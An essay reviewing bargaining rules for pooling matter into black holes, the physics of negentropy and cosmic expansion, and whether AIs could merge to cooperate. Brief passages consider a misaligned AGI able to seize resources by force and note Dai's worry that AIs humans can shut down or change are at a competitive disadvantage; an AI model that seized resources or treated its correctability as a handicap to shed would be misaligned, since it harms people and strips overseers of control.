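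Diffractor's main objection to the CoCo value is that it rewards threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the third post, gives the example of a player who acquires a way to cause an opponent $1,000 of harm at no cost. The competitive part of the game then shifts by half that amount, so the opponent has to pay $500 to avoid harm that nobody wants to carry out.

The same could happen with black holes. If Alice has a mass of 1 and Carol 5, they can make 36 bits together and should get 6 and 30. Suppose Alice can destroy 20 of the 25 bits Carol would have alone, but must sacrifice the 1 bit she would have alone to do it. In a contest Alice would have 0 and Carol 5, so the CoCo value gives Carol 20.5 bits and Alice 15.5, which is 9.5 more than Alice should get, although she contributes no more matter.

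Diffractor traces the problem to one of the conditions behind the CoCo value, that more options should never leave a player worse off. The game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, casts doubt on this condition. A driver whose car has no steering wheel cannot swerve, so a sensible opponent will. Adding a steering wheel gives the driver another option but weakens their position. It may be reasonable to give way to someone who cannot act differently, but that does not justify paying someone who chooses to be dangerous.

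Diffractor suggests using a disagreement point at which each player does what is best for themselves, given what the other does. Alice would not sacrifice her last bit to hurt Carol if talks had already failed, so her threat would no longer count and the division would return to 6 and 30. Diffractor admits this is incomplete. There may be many such disagreement points, and with more than two players it is unclear what a coalition can secure when everyone else might unite, split up or fight.

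One reader objected that an agent who can commit to a policy in advance might choose to carry out threats because this makes others pay, so its threats would accurately describe what it would do. Another saw no real problem with the CoCo value and suggested that people find it ugly because they have empathy and because existing morality is already a kind of bargain that nobody wants to reopen.

I find the first objection harder to dismiss because the post's remedy depends on what players would do after talks fail, and committed players would act differently.

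Diffractor later proposed a two-player rule under which a player's power to destroy the other's utility has no effect on the division, but also described cases suggesting that the rule was still not resistant enough to threats. A reader raised a different problem. If a baker would otherwise throw a loaf away, the rule lets a customer buy it for about a cent, which does not cover the ingredients. The reader's solution was for the two to agree on a price before the baker starts baking.

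### Bargaining between values

One can also use Nash's rule to choose a compromise between moral outlooks, treating each outlook as a player. The rule seems well suited to this because it needs no common unit for measuring what different outlooks value. But it requires a disagreement point, and changing that point can reverse the choice.

Suppose that, compared with the default, one policy is worth 6 to the first outlook and 5 to the second, while another is worth 9 and 3. The products are 30 and 27, so Nash's rule selects the first policy. If only the default changes, becoming worse by 100 for the second outlook, the products become 6 × 105 = 630 and 9 × 103 = 927, so the rule selects the second policy. Both policies now improve so much on the default for the second outlook that the difference between 105 and 103 hardly affects the product. Supporters of the first outlook would therefore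 benefit from making the default very bad for the second, or from persuading everyone that it already is.

In a 2023 model of evidential cooperation, Johannes Treutlein applies bargaining theory to agents who cannot communicate but whose choices are evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do. Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise simply by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, and considers the Nash solution a viable alternative. Coalitions complicate this proposal, as they do Dai's game, because agents with compatible values might do better by compromising only with one another.

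Disagreement points also limit what humans could obtain from a misaligned AGI, an artificial general intelligence whose goals conflict with theirs. Suppose it could certainly seize resources worth 100, but the conflict would cost it 10 and leave humans with nothing. It would reject any settlement that gave it less than 90, so humans could get at most the 10 it would save by avoiding conflict. Nash's rule would give them 5.

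The limit is less severe if the AGI might lose. If humans have a 20% chance of winning all 100, and fighting reduces the AGI's payoff by the same amount as before, its expected payoff from conflict falls to 70. Humans could then get up to 30, and Nash's rule would give them 25. They could get more if they could offer something besides peace, such as work or knowledge that the AGI could not obtain by force. But any such settlement has to remain binding, because if the AGI later becomes strong enough to win with little loss, the threat of conflict will no longer give it a reason to keep its promise.

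## Whether future agents would gain by pooling their matter

Fair division matters only if pooling produces a gain. In Dai's example, the gain comes entirely from a property of black holes, a subject he had been discussing online since 1997.

### Refrigerators for computers

On 14 December 1997 Dai posted *the ultimate refrigerator* to the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for transhumanists. The message started from the fact that computers work better when they are cold. One reason is *Landauer's limit*, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit of information. At temperature T the limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A large radiator in interstellar space can cool a computer to about 3 K, the temperature of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. At 3 K, the limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit.

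Dai thought that only black holes could efficiently cool things much further. A black hole gives off a faint glow called Hawking radiation, at a temperature of

T = ħc³/(8πGMk),

where M is its mass, ħ the reduced Planck constant, c the speed of light and G the gravitational constant. (The version in Dai's message lacks k and a factor of π.) A hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K, which makes erasing a bit some 50 million times cheaper than at 3 K. Heavier holes are colder still. Dai suggested building an insulating shell around a hole, or just pointing a computer's radiators at it.

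Anders Sandberg (1997), replying the next day, liked the idea but noted that the hole's limited surface area would restrict how much entropy it could absorb per second. The economist Robin Hanson (1997) thought the analysis was confused, because erasing a bit uses up one bit of negentropy at any temperature. He wrote, "Negentropy is the real resource; not free energy." A few days later he added that if erasing a bit really used less of this resource at low temperatures, one could build a perpetual motion machine by erasing bits at a low temperature and reversing the operation at a high one. In January 1998 Dai agreed. He also wondered whether some arrangement of ordinary matter might have a maximum entropy that grows with the square of its mass. A civilisation could use such matter as memory and never have to erase anything.

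Although Hanson rejected Dai's reason for using black holes, he supplied the one that Dai later used in the LessWrong post. The most entropy that familiar matter can hold grows in proportion to its mass, but the entropy of a black hole is

S = 4πkGM²/(ħc).

For one solar mass this is about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits. Two such holes have a total of 3 × 10⁷⁷ bits if they stay apart and 6 × 10⁷⁷ if they merge without losing any mass.

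This is only an upper limit on what the owners could use. If the two holes simply collide, the collision produces the extra entropy and nobody benefits. To benefit, the owners would have to extract work while bringing the matter together, use that work for something they value, and put the waste heat into the hole.

They would also have to be patient. Hanson's main worry about black holes was that so little radiation flows at such low temperatures. Dai calculated that a solar-mass hole inside a complete shell at 1 K could remove 6.5 × 10²³ bits per second from the shell, using 6.2 watts. A hole with the mass of the Milky Way and a shell at 0.1 K could remove 6.5 × 10⁴⁴ bits per second, using 6.2 × 10²⁰ watts. But a shell at 1 K is far warmer than the solar-mass hole, and removing each bit still takes a third of the energy it would take at 3 K. For a shell only twice as warm as that hole,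 Dai's formula gives a rate of roughly a thousand bits per second.

The dispute about temperature resumed twenty years later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are asleep, waiting for the universe to cool. By Landauer's limit, a joule would then erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does today. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that their argument assumes the entropy has to go into the background radiation.

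Bennett and colleagues derive Landauer's limit from that assumption. Erasing N random bits removes kN ln 2 of entropy from a memory, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. If the surroundings have a temperature T and are already at their maximum entropy, they can gain it only by absorbing NkT ln 2 of heat. But the universe still contains a lot of matter that is far from its maximum entropy. An ideal heat engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power erasures until their temperatures are equal. It can erase one bit of error for each bit of the pair's initial negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky. Dai was therefore right to divide negentropy rather than energy.

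### The cosmic commons

Dai explained in a 2009 comment why he thought the square was so important. Hanson's essay "Burning the Cosmic Commons" describes a race into space in which colonists use up resources to reach new ones before their rivals. If one large pool is worth much more than many small ones, Dai argued, the far future will probably not be such a race, and there is less need for drastic policies to prevent it. The universe could also support much more life than estimates like those in Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" suggest, because those estimates ignore the square. A thousand equal owners who pool their matter get a thousand times as many bits as they would separately.

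Estimates that treat negentropy as proportional to matter are still common. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, an essay on who should own distant galaxies, assumes that 1,000 galaxies contain about 1,000 times the negentropy of one. But the negentropy available from a black hole grows with the square of its mass, so if each owner could put all their matter into a single hole, someone with 1,000 galaxies would have a million times as much as someone with one. If the owners pooled their matter and divided the negentropy by Dai's rule, the ratio would be 1,000 again. The square relationship would therefore increase inequality only if the owners didn't pool.

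The inference about the race is weaker, because squared returns also make conquest more rewarding. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. It would prefer a 50% chance of all the matter M in the reachable universe, worth M²/2 on average, to a guaranteed half, worth M²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but in Dai's civilisation anyone who cares about bits and has to keep their matter separate would have the same preference.

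Pooling removes this reason to gamble. Two equal owners who share a hole get M²/2 each with certainty, while an even fight would give them the same on average, minus whatever they lose by fighting. But an owner with a 70% chance of winning would expect 0.7M² before those losses and might well refuse half. Dai's game begins after everyone has acquired their matter, whereas Hanson's race is about acquiring it. Colonists who expect to pool later still have a reason to arrive first, since a larger holding brings a larger share. Bennett and colleagues find another incentive to expand, because matter with no negentropy left can still be used to build containers for background radiation, which become useful as the sky outside gets colder.

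### Colder skies and distant galaxies

Dai illustrated his caveat about better places for entropy with the example of an open universe that has no dark energy, where the background temperature falls towards zero and negentropy is essentially infinite. He had made a similar point in 1997, when he told Hanson that patient civilisations in an open universe would do better to hoard their matter until the universe got colder.

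Our universe seems to contain dark energy, which makes its expansion accelerate. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the background radiation will therefore stop cooling in about 1.4 trillion years, at about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. That is far colder than any black hole a civilisation could plausibly build. They estimate that even a black hole of a billion solar masses will be warmer than the background in about 520 billion years.

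The option of releasing heat into the sky threatens the premise of Dai's game more than his caveat suggests. Turning a mass M entirely into heat and releasing it into a sky at temperature T creates Mc²/T of entropy. A black hole of the same mass has an entropy of Mc²/(2T_h), where T_h is the hole's temperature. The sky can therefore take more entropy than the hole once the sky's temperature falls below 2T_h. For a supercluster of galaxies with a mass of 10⁴³ kg, the coldest sky could take about nine billion times as much entropy as the hole. More importantly, the entropy the sky can take is proportional to M, so the owners would gain nothing by pooling their matter.

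It is doubtful that anyone could use such a sky, because the owners would have to turn almost all their matter into heat, wait more than a trillion years, and then release the heat extremely slowly. Bennett and colleagues point out that heat exchange with the background slows as the background's photons thin out, and they are unsure whether the advantage of waiting would hold in a realistic model of the universe. For owners who want to use their negentropy sooner, black holes remain far better than the sky.

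The expansion also limits how much matter anyone can gather. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, estimates that in about 100 billion years all stars outside the Local Group, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, will be permanently out of reach. He proposes that a civilisation could surround distant stars with structures that collect their light and use the energy to propel the stars towards home. Stars of 0.2 to 1 solar masses would be best, because heavier ones burn out on the way and lighter ones don't produce enough power to overcome the expansion. If the civilisation started now and travelled at up to 10% of the speed of light, it could collect such stars from as far as about 50 megaparsecs, or 160 million light-years. At 1% of the speed of light, the limit is about 20 megaparsecs.

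Hooper estimates that this could increase the starlight available to the Local Group 30 billion years from now by a factor of several thousand. However, he assumes that nearly all of a star's output becomes kinetic energy, and doesn't explain how a civilisation would achieve this. If it only reflected the star's light in one direction, a star like the Sun would reach less than a hundredth of the necessary speed after a billion years. *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) proposes moving to the matter instead. Rich galaxy clusters contain up to a thousand times as much matter as the Milky Way, and gravity already holds them together against the expansion of the universe.

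The realistic alternative to separate black holes is probably many regional pools. Suppose there are a million equal galaxies, each worth 1 if its matter stays separate. One universal pool would be worth 10¹², while a thousand pools of a thousand galaxies each would together be worth 10⁹. If the expansion of the universe limited owners to these regional pools, they would lose 99.9% of the theoretical maximum but still have a thousand times more than they would without pooling. The characteristic function would also have to change, because an owner whose galaxy is out of reach adds only that galaxy's separate value to a pool.

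Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Dai's. They expect advanced civilisations to prefer many microscopic black holes to a few large ones. Merging n equal holes multiplies their total entropy by n, but multiplies the time needed to retrieve information by n³. A civilisation that wants to retrieve information within a second needs holes of about 1,200 tonnes, and can increase its storage only by making more of them. Total capacity then grows in proportion to mass, so civilisations have no reason to pool their matter.

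But Dvali and Osmanov are designing a memory, while Dai wanted somewhere to put entropy that nobody would need to read. A 1,200-tonne hole would be useless for that, because its temperature is about 10¹⁷ K and it loses half its mass in about a second. Their argument counts against Dai's to the extent that a civilisation cares about speed. The same was true of Hanson's 1997 complaint about slow radiation.

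### Merging agents

Even if the physics favours pooling, the owners have to be able to agree on it and keep the agreement. Dai considered this problem in *trade or merge?* (2008), published a year to the day before the black-hole post. He noted that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that employees act in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for two AIs, because they could create a third AI to act for both.

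In his 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for instance by combining their utility functions. He concluded that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This was a reply to Hanson, who had hoped that humans could live comfortably on their property among far more capable machines as long as the machines used the same laws with each other. Dai also worried that making AIs safer by letting humans shut them down or change them would put those AIs at a competitive disadvantage, because they seemingly could not merge with AIs that lacked this feature.

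One commenter objected that the main obstacle to cooperation is deciding how to split the benefit, and that AIs would face it too. Dai thought enforcement was usually the larger problem. In big companies, everyone might gain from an agreement to stop shirking and infighting, but nobody could enforce it. The commenter offered war as a counterexample, then partly withdrew it: if both sides knew who would win, they could agree on the result and avoid the losses from fighting.

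Dai answered that this also depends on enforcement. Suppose country A would conquer country B with a probability of 90%, and war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, but if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would raise B's chance of being conquered to 99%. Dai suggested that AIs might find bargaining easier if they could inspect their own utility functions and feed them into a formal bargaining rule. Another commenter thought that AIs could enforce agreements easily enough by inspecting each other's source code, and that the hardest part of bargaining was telling it apart from extortion.

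In the black-hole game, a merger would solve the enforcement problem, because a single agent would control the pool and no owner would have to trust another to hand over a share. The owners would still have to agree on how to divide the bits before they merged. If Alice and Bob each care only about the number of bits they get, and their merged AI maximises 60% of Alice's utility plus 40% of Bob's, it will give every bit to Alice. To get a different split, they would have to write the actual shares into the new agent's goals.

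### Sharing without black holes

Tomasik's main argument for compromise does not depend on negentropy growing with the square of mass. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature as it is, racing against animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild. Each side has a 50% chance of winning total control, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, so each side's expected value is 50. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the diversity of species, while most of the suffering may occur among small animals that the ecologists would miss less. A compromise that protects what each side values most might be worth 60 to each.

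In Tomasik's account, the gain from compromise comes from diminishing returns, since each side satisfies its most important wishes first, whereas in Dai's game the gain comes from increasing returns. Tomasik accepts that a compromise will reflect each side's power, and considers their chances of winning a fight the natural basis for dividing the gains.

Distance makes such agreements harder to maintain. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, is 110 million light-years across, so a congress at its centre would need about 110 million years to gather representatives and send back its decisions. Even then, it would be hard to check compliance in remote galaxies. Tomasik therefore thinks the best time to divide the reachable universe is before the first probes leave. The factions could assign each other separate regions, or agree on a compromise and send it everywhere, which would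 remove the temptation to colonise more than one's share.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a larger gain. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations for a million galaxies of the shared good, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards. Unlike Dai's owners, they don't have to move any matter, so cosmic expansion is much less of an obstacle.

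This agreement is harder to sustain than Dai's pool because someone who keeps their own simulations still benefits from the shared good that others create, whereas an owner who stays out of the pool gets none of the joint gain. Everyone therefore has an incentive to free-ride. Forethought considers this problem surprisingly hard to solve even with advanced technology, since people might alter their own values to stop caring about the shared good and so have no reason to help fund it. It recommends distributing power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to fund what they jointly value.

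A second model shows why the distribution of power matters. Ten billion people share $100 trillion. Each values simulations five billion times as much as the common good and also wants some ordinary comforts. If they coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the common good and $1 trillion on comforts. If they don't, they spend nothing on the common good. A dictator who owns everything also spends nothing on it. With fewer than five billion people, coordination would not help either.

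These results depend heavily on the assumption that people value each additional unit of simulations and of the common good as much as the last. Forethought notes that human behaviour today also fits a model in which people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good, whatever it costs. If such people coordinated, they would get more of the common good for their money but would not spend more on it.
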